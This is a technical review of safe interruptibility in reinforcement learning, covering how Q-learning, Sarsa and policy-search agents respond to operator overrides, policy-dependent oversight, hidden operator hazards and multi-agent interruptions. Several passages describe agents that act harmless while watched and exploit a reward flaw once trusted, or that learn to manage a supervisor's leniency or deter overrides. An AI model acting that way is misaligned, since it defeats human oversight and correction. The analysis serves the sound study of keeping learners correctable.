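The cap in the theorem is θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), so the second factor shrinks only as a power of log t. The probabilities still sum to infinity after they are multiplied by the chance that a burst starts. The agent would then expose the error with probability 1, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled. Bursts also become rarer, so the agent follows its settled policy almost all the time, and the average gap to the optimal policy goes to zero, as the weak version of safe interruptibility requires.

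### Reacting to a proposed action

A supervisor who approves or blocks each action sees the agent's proposal before she decides. Suppose that a veto replaces the proposed action with another one. The interruption formula from 2016 does not describe this, because there the decision to interrupt does not depend on which action the base policy has just chosen. The proof is easy to extend, though. The base policy proposes any action x with a probability of at least ε/m, and a veto fails with a probability of at least 1 − θ, so

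P(the agent executes x) ≥ (1 − θ) · ε/m

This is the same bound as for an operator who never sees the proposal, so the caps in Proposition 11 still work. The Q-learning target does not change either.

With a cap of 1, a supervisor can veto x every time, and the agent's entry for x then never changes from its initial value. More exploration does not help, because she also blocks exploratory proposals of x.

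Vetoing one action can also leave others untested. Suppose that in the two-state example the supervisor always vetoes action a in s1 and makes the agent take b instead. The agent never reaches s2, so three of the four entries in its table never change. If those entries start at 0, the agent learns to value staying in s1 at 1.8 but still values going to s2 at 0, although the true value of going is 2. If the entry for going starts at 3, the agent never stops proposing to go, and the supervisor has to veto it every time. That wrong starting value also raises the agent's value for staying to 0.9 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.4.

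A machine that sees the proposals can use a cap that approaches 1 faster than those in Proposition 11. Suppose the veto fails with probability 1/k the k-th time the agent proposes x in this state. These failure probabilities sum to infinity, so the agent executes x infinitely often as long as it keeps proposing it.

Take two actions, ε = 1/√n and a supervisor who always vetoes x. If the agent ranks x highest, x gets past the visit-based cap about 194 times in the first 10,000 visits, but past the new cap only about 10 times. If the agent ranks x lowest, both caps let it through about 5 times. The visit-based cap has to be loose because a failed veto helps only if it coincides with a proposal of x. The new cap makes a draw only when the agent has already proposed x. (As stated, the first veto of each action always fails. A failure probability of c′/k with a small c′ avoids this.)

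For machines that can see the proposed action, this answers the question that Orseau and Armstrong left open about a faster cap.

### Reacting to the whole policy

A supervisor might also examine the agent's whole policy, for example by testing it in a simulator before letting it act. Langlois and Everitt model such cases with the Modified-Action Markov Decision Process (MAMDP), an ordinary MDP plus a function P_A(a | π, s) that gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s if its policy is π. This probability may depend on what π would do in other states. The function can also describe exploration noise or damage to a robot's motors.

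P_A can react to the policy, but the function does not change over time. The model therefore covers an operator who follows one fixed rule for responding to policies, but not one who changes her rule. The 2016 interruption scheme doesn't strictly fit the model either, because its cap rises over time.

Langlois and Everitt define two incentives that overrides can create. An *adversarial state incentive*, which ordinary Sarsa has, favours policies that steer the environment towards states where overrides are less restrictive. An *adversarial policy incentive* favours changing the policy itself to escape an override at the current step, for example by making a neural network falsely appear harmless to an overseer who inspects it.

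A causal diagram of what a learning algorithm optimises can reveal these incentives. An incentive exists only if P_A affects some reward along two paths, one through the choice of policy and one that bypasses it. If the paths meet before the policy has affected a state, it is a policy incentive. Otherwise, it is a state incentive.

They then compare four objectives, which all have the same solutions in an ordinary MDP but not in a MAMDP.

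| Objective | How it treats overrides | Example | Adversarial incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | Counts all of them | Evolution strategies | State and policy |
| Bellman optimality | Ignores them, since it uses the best next action | Q-learning | None |
| Virtual policy value | Ignores them, since it draws the next action before any override | Safe Sarsa (Virtual Sarsa) | None |
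| Empirical policy value | Counts those at later steps, since it uses the next executed action | Ordinary Sarsa (Empirical Sarsa) | State only |

*Discovering Agents* (2022), a later causal analysis that includes the same model, notes that an agent generally gets less reward when it ignores how the overrides work.

The convergence theorem in Langlois and Everitt covers any rule that updates a table towards r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where some procedure Λₜ selects a′. It has three conditions:

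1. The procedure Λₜ converges uniformly to a fixed procedure Λ.
2. The learning rates meet the usual two conditions on their sums, which also requires infinite exploration.
3. Some table is a fixed point of the update under Λ.

For Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, Λ picks the highest-valued action regardless of P_A, so both converge to Q∗. The theorem assumes infinite exploration but does not guarantee it, and Langlois and Everitt warn that an ε-greedy agent might not explore a MAMDP. A supervisor who blocks some action under every policy would violate that assumption.

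The caps from 2016 also guarantee the exploration bound when an operator reacts to the agent's current policy, because that policy results from experience and random draws that have already happened. The rest of the Q-learning proof doesn't involve P_A, so P_A could also change over time.

### What the learners did under policy-dependent oversight

Langlois and Everitt built a small environment called Simulation-Oversight, in which the agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real. It gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. It can then complete the task as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent does the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, she forces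 the agent to abort, for a reward of −3.

They trained each of four algorithms in 100 separate runs of 10 million steps, and all runs of a given algorithm ended with the same policy. In another environment, the Exp Inverting Bandit, the agent picks one of three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the override favours the actions the policy makes least likely. They also tested REINFORCE in this environment, which adjusts a policy's probabilities directly.

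| Algorithm | Task chosen | Action in simulation | Action in reality | Average reward implied by the rules | Average reward in the bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | −0.46 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | −0.46 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 | −0.46 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 | 0.55 |
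| REINFORCE | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | −0.54 |

An agent that always chose the real task and completed it honestly would earn 1.8 in Simulation-Oversight. Empirical Sarsa does not find this policy. It learns that the real task ends badly, so it chooses the simulation, where it exploits because that earns 1 rather than 0. It doesn't connect its behavior in simulation with the override in reality.

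The evolution strategy does respond to that connection. It behaves well in simulation, where the supervisor is watching, and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of "treacherous turn", in which an agent underperforms on purpose until a supervisor trusts it with higher stakes. They say Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their low reward, because the supervisor catches them every time and can see that the reward function is faulty. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether designers can easily make policy-search algorithms safely interruptible. At least this one is not safely interruptible as it stands.

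The results also support their objection to attributing such differences to whether learning is on-policy or off-policy. They classify only Q-learning as off-policy, yet Virtual Sarsa behaves exactly like it, and the other three algorithms differ from it and from each other. The objective an algorithm optimises, rather than its on-policy label, predicts how it will respond to overrides.

The environments are tiny, and the evolution strategy needed far more training data than the other algorithms to find its policy. For the off-switch and whisky gridworld experiments, the paper's main text gives 100 million training steps, but its appendix gives 10 million. The appendix and the commands given in the released code (Langlois, *MAMDP Experiments*) both specify 10 runs, but the plots show 15.

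### A feedback loop

Suppose the operator in the two-state example reviews the agent's behaviour after every 10,000 visits to s1. If the agent entered s2 on more than half of those visits, she is strict during the next 10,000 and forces the worthless action in s2 with probability 0.8. Otherwise she is lenient and forces it with probability 0.1.

A Sarsa agent with a learning rate of 0.01 that explores on one step in ten first learns to enter s2 under lenient treatment. When the operator turns strict, fewer than 20 trips are enough to make staying in s1 look better. For the rest of the block, the agent mostly stays, and its value for going to s2 falls to about 1.54.

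The operator sees that the agent has mostly stayed away from s2 and turns lenient. By now the agent enters s2 only when it explores, on about 5% of its visits to s1. It needs about 140 lenient trips to s2 before going there looks better again, which takes about 2,800 visits to s1. On the remaining 7,000 or so visits it goes to s2, so the operator turns strict and the cycle starts again.

Q-learning does not cycle, because the operator's strictness does not affect its targets. It keeps entering s2, and the operator stays strict permanently after the first review.

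Smaller learning rates would not give Sarsa a stable policy. If the rates shrink as 1/(k + 1) after k updates and exploration fades slowly enough, its values for going and staying should both approach 1.8, but the agent's preference between them keeps changing. The average probability of interruption over its trips then approaches 0.3, the threshold at which the two choices tie.

If the operator reads the policy directly instead of counting past visits, the loop becomes a MAMDP. No table is then a fixed point for a greedy agent, because going is better only if she is lenient, and she is lenient only if the agent stays. Langlois and Everitt give a similar example in their appendix, where an action is best until the agent chooses it with certainty, at which point an override replaces it with a much worse one. They conclude that the empirical policy value objective may have no solution, but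 claim that Empirical Sarsa converges whenever a solution exists.

This claim is too strong. Reverse the operator's rule, so that she is lenient with a policy that enters s2 and strict with one that stays in s1. Sarsa now has two fixed points:

| Policy | Probability of interruption | Value of going to s2 | Value of staying in s1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter s2 | 0.1 | 1.93 | 1.87 |
| Stay in s1 | 0.8 | 1.55 | 1.80 |

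Each table is a fixed point, because the policy that is best according to its values also produces those values. All three conditions of the convergence theorem can hold here, yet the theorem implies that there is only one fixed point.

The error is in the contraction step of the printed proof, which uses the same next-action distribution for the current table and the fixed-point table. If the operator reacts to the policy, a different table means a different policy and so a different distribution. The results for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa still hold, because taking the maximum is a contraction anyway. Empirical Sarsa also converges if the overrides depend only on the state, as they do in the 2016 proofs. If the overrides depend on the policy, the values Empirical Sarsa converges to may depend on its initial guesses and on chance.

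### Learning in an environment that reacts

Performative reinforcement learning studies the same kind of loop in general. The idea comes from *Performative Prediction* (2020), about predictions that change what they predict. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to environments whose rewards and transition probabilities depend on the policy in use. Write M(π) for the environment that results from using π. They distinguish two goals:

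- A policy π is *performatively stable* if no other policy earns more in M(π).
- A policy π is *performatively optimal* if no other policy π′ earns more in its own environment M(π′).

In the two-state loop with the original rule, always entering s2 is worth 1.47 because the operator is strict, and always staying in s1 is worth 1.8. An agent that enters on just under half of its visits keeps the operator lenient and earns about 1.88, close to the best possible. No policy is stable, because her response jumps from 0.1 to 0.8 and never equals 0.3.

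A stable policy is possible if the operator responds more smoothly. Let f be the share of visits on which the agent enters s2, and suppose the operator interrupts with probability 0.1 + 0.7f. The stable policy enters s2 on 2/7 of visits, which makes the interruption probability exactly 0.3, and has a value of 1.80. The optimal policy enters s2 on about 14% of visits and has a value of 1.81.

Even here, an agent that repeatedly retrains on its latest environment would not find the stable policy. The best policy is to always enter while interruptions are rare and to never enter once they are frequent, so the agent jumps between the two. Mandal and colleagues avoid this by subtracting from the agent's objective a penalty that grows with a constant λ. The penalty discourages the agent from concentrating on a few actions and makes its policy change gradually. They prove that retraining converges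 if λ is large enough compared with how strongly the environment reacts. For the smooth operator, their condition requires a λ of more than 500. Since no reward exceeds 1, the penalty would outweigh the task's rewards.

Much smaller penalties worked in the experiments, where one agent steered an actor across a grid and other agents could override its direction by majority vote. With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge when the other agents responded very sharply to the first agent's policy. When they responded more mildly, retraining converged only if λ was large enough. Retraining used full knowledge of how the other agents would respond to the latest policy, which a robot learning from its own experience would not have.

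Real operators may also take time to adjust. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) covers environments that depend on both their own previous state and the current policy, which would fit an operator whose habits change slowly.

All of this work makes other people's reactions part of the problem that the agent should solve, which safe interruptibility is meant to prevent. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier algorithms for settling on stable but suboptimal policies and looks for an algorithm that reaches the optimum. In the two-state loop, such an algorithm would learn to enter s2 just rarely enough to keep the operator lenient. This may be harmless in a recommender system that adapts to its users, but a supervisor would not want an agent to manage her this way.

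Q-learning has no incentive to manage its supervisor, but it still affects what she does. In the loop, it keeps her strict forever because it never stops entering s2. It could also make her less careful. Suppose she vetoes a dangerous action every time, and the agent's initial estimate of that action's value is too high. The agent will propose the action at almost every opportunity, and after a thousand identical requests she may start to approve them without looking. The agent's updates don't reward it for this, but no convergence theorem rules it out.

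## What if operators know more than the agent, or intervene in the world itself?

Even tabular Q-learning can learn the wrong behaviour if the operator sees a danger that the agent cannot, or if she changes what happens in the world instead of only choosing the agent's actions. A log that stores the wrong action can cause a similar problem. In each case, the average outcome the agent records for an action depends on the operator, so the Q-learning target does too.

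### A hazard that only the operator sees

Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses whether to go or wait. Waiting gives a reward of 0. Going gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, but with probability 0.2 there is a hazard and the reward is −10. The average reward for going is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the robot should wait. It faces the same choice again whatever it does, so only the immediate rewards matter.

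The operator can see hazards that the robot cannot. Whenever the robot tries to go into one, she calls for an override, which makes it wait with probability θ. In 1,000 attempts to go, the robot meets no hazard 800 times and receives a total reward of 800. At θ = 0.9, the operator stops 180 of the other 200 attempts, and the remaining 20 bring a total reward of −200. The robot's records then contain 820 executed "go" steps with a total reward of 600, an average of 0.73, so with Q-learning it learns to prefer going.

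For any θ, the recorded average is

(2θ − 1.2) / (1 − 0.2θ)

which is positive once θ is above 0.6.

| θ | Recorded average for "go" | Reward per attempt with the operator present | Reward per attempt after she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.22 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.78 | −1.2 |

The mistake is hard to notice while the operator is there, because going does earn more than waiting when she is supervising. If she leaves for good, the robot loses 1.2 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, its policy is then worth 12 less than the optimal one.

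The convergence proof assumes that, given the state and the executed action, the reward does not depend on the operator, and this assumption fails here. Orseau and Armstrong avoid the problem by letting the initiation function I depend only on the agent's state or, in their general definition, its history, neither of which includes the hazard. Safe Sarsa makes the same error because the bias is in the reward, not the next action. More exploration doesn't help, since the operator also stops exploratory attempts. A rising cap makes the bias worse, and under the schedule θ = 1 − 1/√n, the cap passes 0.6 at the seventh visit.

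Statisticians call this confounding. The hazard affects both whether the robot executes the action and how much reward the action yields. Similarly, if a doctor gives a risky drug only to patients she judges strong enough to survive it, the drug will look safer in hospital records than it is.

A standard correction gives more weight to the kinds of cases that the records underrepresent. If the log shows which attempts the operator tried to stop, the learner can weight each one that got through by 1/(1 − θ). At θ = 0.9, the 20 hazardous steps then count as 200, and the average becomes (800 − 2,000)/1,000 = −1.2, which is correct. But the learner must also know θ and whether the operator called for an override, neither of which ordinary Q-learning needs. The method also can't work with a cap of 1, because no hazardous attempt would get through.

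### If the robot can see the button

The confounding disappears if the operator presses the button before the robot chooses and the robot's state includes the press. The reward for going is then −10 when she has pressed and 1 when she has not. Once she has pressed, whether the override takes effect depends only on the cap's random draw, which is independent of the hazard. Q-learning with a suitable cap learns to go only when the button is unpressed. This policy gives an average reward of 0.8 per step, more than always waiting.

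Leaving the button out of the Q-table is harmless when the presses carry no information about outcomes, but it causes the error with this operator.

The drawback of putting it in is that the robot comes to rely on her to find the hazards. If she notices only a share β of them, the average reward for going with the button unpressed is (2β − 1.2)/(1 − 0.2β), the same formula as before with β in place of θ. Going is right if she notices more than 60% of the hazards. If that share falls from 90% to 50%, the robot should start to wait, but a table that has averaged thousands of rewards will change slowly. If she goes home, the button stays unpressed and the robot goes every time.

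The definition of safe interruptibility doesn't rule out this last failure. It compares policies in a world without overrides, but the button presses are part of the environment, so the operator can still press the button in that world.

### Storing the proposed action

Q-learning's guarantee requires a log of executed actions. But a robot's software often has several layers, and if operators override the policy in a layer near the motors, the log may store the actions the policy proposed instead of the ones the robot executed.

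In the two-state example, action a takes the robot from s1 to s2, where the operator forces the worthless action b with probability p. If the robot proposes a in s2 and the log stores that proposal, the entry for a in s2 moves towards

(1 − p) · 1 + p · 0 + 0.5 · (value of s1)

This lowers the value of going to s2, and once p is above 0.3, Q-learning prefers to stay in s1. Sarsa has the same threshold with a correct log. At p = 0.9, the learned values are:

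| State and action | Q-learning, executed action stored | Sarsa, executed action stored | Q-learning, proposed action stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, a | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| s1, b | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| s2, a | 2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| s2, b | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The faulty log does more damage than Sarsa's update does. Sarsa still gives action a in state s2 a lead of 1, whereas Q-learning with the faulty log gives it a lead of only 0.1, which shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. If a supervisor vetoed particular proposals, Q-learning with the faulty log would also learn to propose whatever she allows, an incentive Sarsa doesn't have.

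At p = 0.9, Q-learning avoids s2 even if the log is wrong for only 5% of overrides. Out of 1,000 proposals of a in s2, the robot executes 100, and the log wrongly records a for another 45, so 31% of the updates to the entry for a come from b. An engineer who checks a random sample of the log would find errors in only 4.5% of the steps in s2. A better check is to force an action that the policy didn't propose and see which entry changes.

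### When the operator moves the robot

An operator who carries a robot indoors, like the one in the warehouse, does more than choose its actions. The log may correctly record that the robot went outside, but she partly determines the reward and the next state. To fit Orseau and Armstrong's framework, she would have to drive the robot indoors with its own motors, so that the log records each step as an action the robot executed.

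Suppose that in the two-state example she sometimes catches the robot as it takes a in s1 and puts it back in s1 without a reward. If she does this with probability p, the average target for a in s1 is

(1 − p) · [1 + 0.5 · (value of s2)] + p · [0.5 · (value of s1)]

When p is above 1/7, Q-learning favors staying in s1. If the operator changes how often she catches the robot, Q-learning's target changes too. Q-learning then has the problem that only Sarsa had when she just forced the robot's actions.

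The effect of such interventions is limited if they are small. Let H be the Bellman operator for the task without the operator, and Q∗ its fixed point. Let Hₜ be the Bellman operator at step t, including whatever she does to the rewards and transitions. Suppose that Hₜ never moves any entry of Q∗ by more than δ. Since each Hₜ is a contraction,

max |HₜQₜ − Q∗| ≤ max |HₜQₜ − HₜQ∗| + max |HₜQ∗ − Q∗| ≤ γ · max |Qₜ − Q∗| + δ

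The learning rates average out the noise. If D is the largest error that persists in the long run, then D ≤ γD + δ, and so

D ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the table's final error is at most 1. An operator who lowers every reward by 0.1 causes an error of exactly 1, so no general bound can be tighter.

Small errors in the table may not affect behaviour. In the two-state example, catching the robot with probability p lowers the target for a in s1 from 2 to 2 − p, so δ = p and the error is at most 2p. The two actions in s1 differ in value by 0.1, so their ranking stays correct as long as every entry is wrong by less than 0.05. Q-learning therefore still learns the right policy if she always keeps p below 2.5%, however irregular her interventions are. If p is constant, the limit is higher, because the preference changes only at p = 1/7.

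### Published results on changing environments

Szita, Takács and Lörincz (2002), in *ε-MDPs*, study environments whose transition probabilities vary over time but stay close to those of a fixed "base" MDP. For each state and action, the differences in probability add up to at most ε. Repeated updates then need not have a fixed point, so the most one can expect is a table close to the base MDP's optimal values (section *MDPs in Varying Environments*). A theorem in the section *Q-learning in Generalized ε-MDPs* bounds the eventual error by 2γMε/(1 − γ), where M is the difference between the highest and lowest optimal Q-values. The theorem requires the average rewards to stay fixed, so it would not cover the operator who catches the robot and withholds its reward.

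*Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) lets the rewards drift as well. Its limits on the drift only have to hold eventually, so a finite number of large interventions does no lasting harm. The error is at most 4d/(1 − γ), where d bounds how far the drift can move the optimal values.

To compare the bounds, suppose γ = 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and only the transitions drift, with ε = 0.01. At most ε/2 of the probability then moves from one next state to another, so δ in the direct argument is at most γMε/2, where M is at most 10.

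| Bound | Formula in this case | Eventual error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct argument above | γMε / (2(1 − γ)) | 0.45 |
| Szita and colleagues | 2γMε / (1 − γ) | 1.8 |
| Csáji and Monostori | 4γε / (1 − γ)³ | 36 |

The last bound is too large to be informative here, since every Q-value lies between 0 and 10. Csáji and Monostori measure drift by how far the optimal values move, and their bound on that movement contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)². The theorem then multiplies that bound by 4/(1 − γ).

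Their theorem has to be loose because it covers stranger update rules than Q-learning. In one of their examples, two contractions alternate, one with its fixed point at 1 and the other at −1. The value starts at 0 and moves further from 0 at each step, until it swings between about 19 and −19. Bellman operators can't produce these growing swings, because raising the entries of a table never lowers the result.

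A modest error in the values can still lead to a large loss. According to a standard result cited by Csáji and Monostori, a policy that looks one step ahead using a table of state values can lose up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times the table's largest error, or 18 times at γ = 0.9.

All these bounds assume that the environment stays near one fixed MDP. If an operator's habits drift slowly but without limit, the environment eventually leaves any such neighbourhood. Suppose the target for one entry rises by 0.001 at each update. After 1,000 updates, a plain average of all the targets is about 0.5 too low, while an entry with a constant learning rate of 0.1 is only about 0.01 too low. A constant rate tracks the operator better, but the usual convergence theorem doesn't cover constant rates.

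### Interventions that fade away

If the operator moves the robot less and less often, the error can disappear. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (Shen and Jaillet, 2026) states that Q-learning converges to Q∗ if the differences in rewards and transitions shrink to zero. This fits the proof for a fixed environment, whose convergence lemma already allows an error cₜ that goes to zero. Physical interventions therefore have to become rarer, while the cap on forced actions has to rise to 1.

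Shen and Jaillet also claim that if the drift fades at least as fast as 1/√t, so does the error in the table, up to a logarithmic factor. This cannot be right for discounts above 1/2. A counterexample has one state with one action, a reward of 0, γ = 0.9, no drift, and an entry that starts at 1. With their learning rate of 1/k, the k-th update multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1/k, so the entry is still about 0.24 after a million updates. The error shrinks only as 1/t^0.1, with the same exponent as in their own lemma on learning rates. This does not affect their claim that the table converges.

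A designer might also replace an outcome that the operator changed with a prediction of what would have happened without her. Shen and Jaillet use predictions similarly in a simulated hotel, where bookings can be changed or cancelled up to 14 days after the pricing decision. A model fitted to past bookings estimates the missing revenue so that the agent can learn immediately. If the model is not updated, its errors cause lasting errors in the Q-values.

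In a stable market, using the model made no detectable difference compared with waiting for the real outcomes. Across ten scenarios that varied demand and competition, it raised revenue significantly in five, by up to 12.4%, and did worse in two. In three further tests, the simulated customers behaved in ways the model's structure could not represent, and revenue was 1.4% to 2.6% lower. A prediction of the reward a robot would have received if nobody had moved it could go wrong in the same way, especially in dangerous situations, where the operator nearly always steps in and there is little data on what happens otherwise.

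### Operators with hidden moods

An operator may intervene more when she is tired or has lost trust in the robot. Csáji and Monostori mention workers' fatigue and mood as hidden factors that affect how long tasks take in a factory. If past events influence such a factor and the robot's state leaves it out, the environment is no longer Markov.

An operator's hidden mood doesn't harm Q-learning if it affects only when she forces an action. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a more general condition for convergence in non-Markov environments. It builds on earlier proofs for "Q-uniform" environments, in which histories that look the same to the agent also have the same optimal Q-values. Forced actions fit this pattern because they don't change the optimal values.

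The operator's mood does matter if she moves the robot. Suppose the robot can go or wait, and waiting gives a reward of 0.6. She is relaxed if the robot waited at the previous step and alert if it tried to go. When the robot tries to go, it gets 1 if she is relaxed, because she lets it go, and 0 if she is alert, because she carries it back. The robot's table has only one state, so it has the same values whether she is relaxed or alert.

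If the robot tries to go with probability f at every step, she is relaxed on a fraction 1 − f of its attempts, and Q-learning records an average reward of 1 − f for going. This average is 0.9 when the data come from a policy that tries to go 10% of the time, so going looks better than waiting, but it falls to 0.1 when the policy tries 90% of the time, and waiting then looks better. The limit of Q-learning now depends on the policy that produced the data.

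Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, prove that Q-learning still converges in such environments. The policy that produces the data must be fixed and depend only on the agent's state, every action must keep occurring in every state, and the whole process must have stable long-run frequencies. The limit is the solution of

Q(s, a) = r̄(s, a) + γ · Σ q(s′ | s, a) · max over b of Q(s′, b), summing over all next states s′

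where r̄ and q are the long-run average reward and transition probabilities for each state and action. The data policy does not appear in this equation, but it helps determine the averages, as the example shows.

An ordinary ε-greedy learner violates the first condition because its policy changes with its table. In the example, once going looks good, the robot tries it more often, which makes the operator alert and lowers the recorded value of going. The robot then mostly waits, the operator relaxes, and going looks good again. With a constant learning rate, Q-learning can keep cycling like this, as Sarsa did with an operator who reviewed its behaviour.

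Chandak and colleagues also bound how far the limit is from the values an agent could achieve by using its full history. Suppose knowing the full history never changes the probability of any set of next observations by more than ε, compared with knowing only the agent's state and action. With rewards between 0 and 1, the learned values are then wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9, an ε of 0.01 allows an error of up to 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. They found no good bound on how quickly this kind of error averages out during learning.

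Their remedy is to give the agent a better summary of the past. They trained a neural network to predict the next observation and used its internal state as the agent's state. On three control tasks with missing information, such as balancing a pole without seeing its speed, this agent learned, while a standard one given only the current observation made little progress. Each comparison was a single run, so the evidence is weak. A simpler approach uses a fixed window of recent observations as the state. Kara and Yüksel cite a proof that Q-learning then converges to nearly optimal values under a "filter stability" condition, which roughly means that older information stops mattering.

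But these methods aim for the best policy in a world that includes the operator. In the example, the robot can tell the operator's mood by remembering just its last action, which makes the environment Markov again. With a discount of 0.5, Q-learning then values going at 1.73 when she is relaxed and waiting at 1.47 when she is alert. The robot learns to manage her mood by waiting once after every trip so that she relaxes, then going again. This earns 0.8 per step, more than the 0.6 from always waiting, but without an operator the robot could go every time and earn 1.

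## Can interrupted experience be deleted, and what if several learners are interrupted?

If interruptions bias an agent's records, deleting the individual interrupted steps can correct the bias, and groups of learners sometimes need this. But deleting whole episodes can make an agent choose the wrong action.

### Deleting whole episodes

Suppose an agent repeats a task in separate episodes. In the starting state s0, action b leads to a state worth 1/2. Action a leads to s1, from which the agent moves with equal probability to s3, for no reward, or to s4, for a reward of 2/3. With a discount of γ, a is worth γ/3 and b is worth γ/2, so the agent should choose b.

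Now the operator interrupts the agent every time it enters s3, and the designer deletes every episode in which this happens. In the remaining episodes, s1 always leads to s4. Action a now appears to be worth 2γ/3, so the agent chooses it and enters s3 in half of its episodes, where b would have kept it out. Because its records contain no interruptions, this agent is interrupted more often, whereas ordinary Sarsa learns to avoid interruptions.

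The operator doesn't have to interrupt every time. If she interrupts a share p of the visits to s3, the recorded value of s1 is

(2/3) / (2 − p)

which exceeds 1/2 once p is above 2/3. A cap that rises to 1 eventually passes this point, and more exploration doesn't help.

The error arises because whether an episode is kept depends on what happened after the agent chose a. A hospital would make the same mistake if it judged an operation only by the patients who left alive. Statisticians call this post-treatment selection. *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) analyses it in studies that use records of stops or arrests to estimate discrimination in the later use of force. If racial bias has already influenced who appears in those records, the studies can severely underestimate discrimination.

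If the designer deleted only the step on which the operator took over in s3, the move from s1 to s3 would stay in the records and s1 would keep its value of 1/3. A single Q-learning agent doesn't need even this deletion, because a forced step still correctly shows what the executed action does.

### Reweighting instead of deleting

A designer can also keep the interrupted episodes and correct for them. Armstrong, in *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies*, studies this for agents that estimate an action's value by averaging the total reward that followed it in complete episodes. Each episode gets a weight, the product over its later steps of

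π(a | s) / ρ(a | s)

where π is the base policy and ρ the interrupted policy. As in the correction for the hidden hazard, cases that interruptions make rare count for more, and the agent must know how likely the interruptions were.

If θ is capped at 1 − 1/log n in the n-th episode, the estimates converge to the base policy's values, even if the interruption policy changes between episodes. If the cap is instead 1 − 1/(n log n), which approaches 1 faster, the estimates can fail to converge even though every possible episode still occurs infinitely often.

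Armstrong's counterexample has a state in which the base policy chooses with equal probability between rewards of −1 and −3, for an average of −2. Interruptions always force the −3. Episodes with the −1 become very rare, but one at episode n has a weight of n log n, more than the combined weight of all earlier episodes. If one occurs around the millionth episode, the estimate jumps to about −15. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes gives about −1.1, which is also wrong. Safe Sarsa would converge to −2 here, because it learns the value of each action separately and only needs to try both infinitely often.

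Reweighting can fail even at a constant θ of 0.5 if the interruptions within an episode depend on each other. If an operator always overrides exactly one of two consecutive choices, the agent never experiences an episode in which it makes both choices itself, and reweighting the other episodes cannot make up for the missing ones.

### A definition for several learners

When several agents learn together, one agent's interruptions can distort what another learns. El Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Both earn reward for speed and lose some for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is right behind him, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to tailgate because the penalty is smaller than the reward it would lose if Adam braked, and this deters Adam from using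 his override even though it still works.

Running Q-learning separately in each car doesn't solve this. Adam's car is part of the environment for Bob's car, so Adam's braking changes the rewards and next states that Bob's car records.

The 2016 definition is also hard to apply, because one agent's optimal policy depends on what the others do, and many learning rules never settle in games. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic safe interruptibility*, which concerns each update instead of the final policy. For any initiation functions and interruption policies, it requires that

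1. some sequence of caps rising to 1 lets the agents execute every joint action (one action per agent) infinitely often in every state, and

2. for every agent, P(Qₜ₊₁ = q | all tables at t, s, a, θ) = P(Qₜ₊₁ = q | all tables at t, s, a).

Here a is the action in the agent's table, which may be the joint action or only the agent's own. The second condition means that, given the state, the action and the current tables, an update has the same distribution at every θ, including θ = 0. The fixed points of the learning rule therefore cannot depend on the cap.

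A reviewer of El Mhamdi and colleagues asked whether this definition implies the original one, or the reverse. Neither implies the other in general. An agent that never updates its table trivially meets the second condition, but it fails the original definition unless its initial guesses happen to be good. Conversely, if a designer adds a bonus of 1 − θₜ to every reward in Q-learning, the bonus fades as the cap rises, so the agent still converges to Q∗ and meets the original definition. But its updates depend on θ, which violates the second condition.

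The definition also does not specify which of several fixed points the agents reach. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that interruptions can favour one fixed point by making some updates more frequent than others.

### Learners that see every action

*Joint action learners* observe what every agent did and keep a separate entry for each joint action. They satisfy the definition if they explore enough and their learning rule is neutral, which here means that updates don't depend on θ, given the state, the joint action and the tables. Q-learning qualifies because the joint action determines the probabilities of the reward and the next state. If Adam's car brakes, Bob's car stores the result under "Adam brakes", whether or not the braking was an interruption.

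Tables of joint actions grow quickly with the number of agents. With ten agents and five actions each, such a table needs 5¹⁰ entries per state, almost ten million, while a table of one agent's own actions needs five.

Correct values don't guarantee unbiased choices either. If Bob's car predicts Adam's next move from how often Adam has braked, the forced braking still affects its decisions. El Mhamdi and colleagues write that the definition should then cover every quantity the policy depends on. In the published version, they recommend minimax, which chooses the action with the best worst case and so ignores what the other agents usually do.

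Exploration is harder with several agents, because in the worst case they must all escape interruption and explore at the same moment. For m agents, El Mhamdi and colleagues propose

ε = c/n^(1/m) and θ = 1 − c′/n^(1/m)

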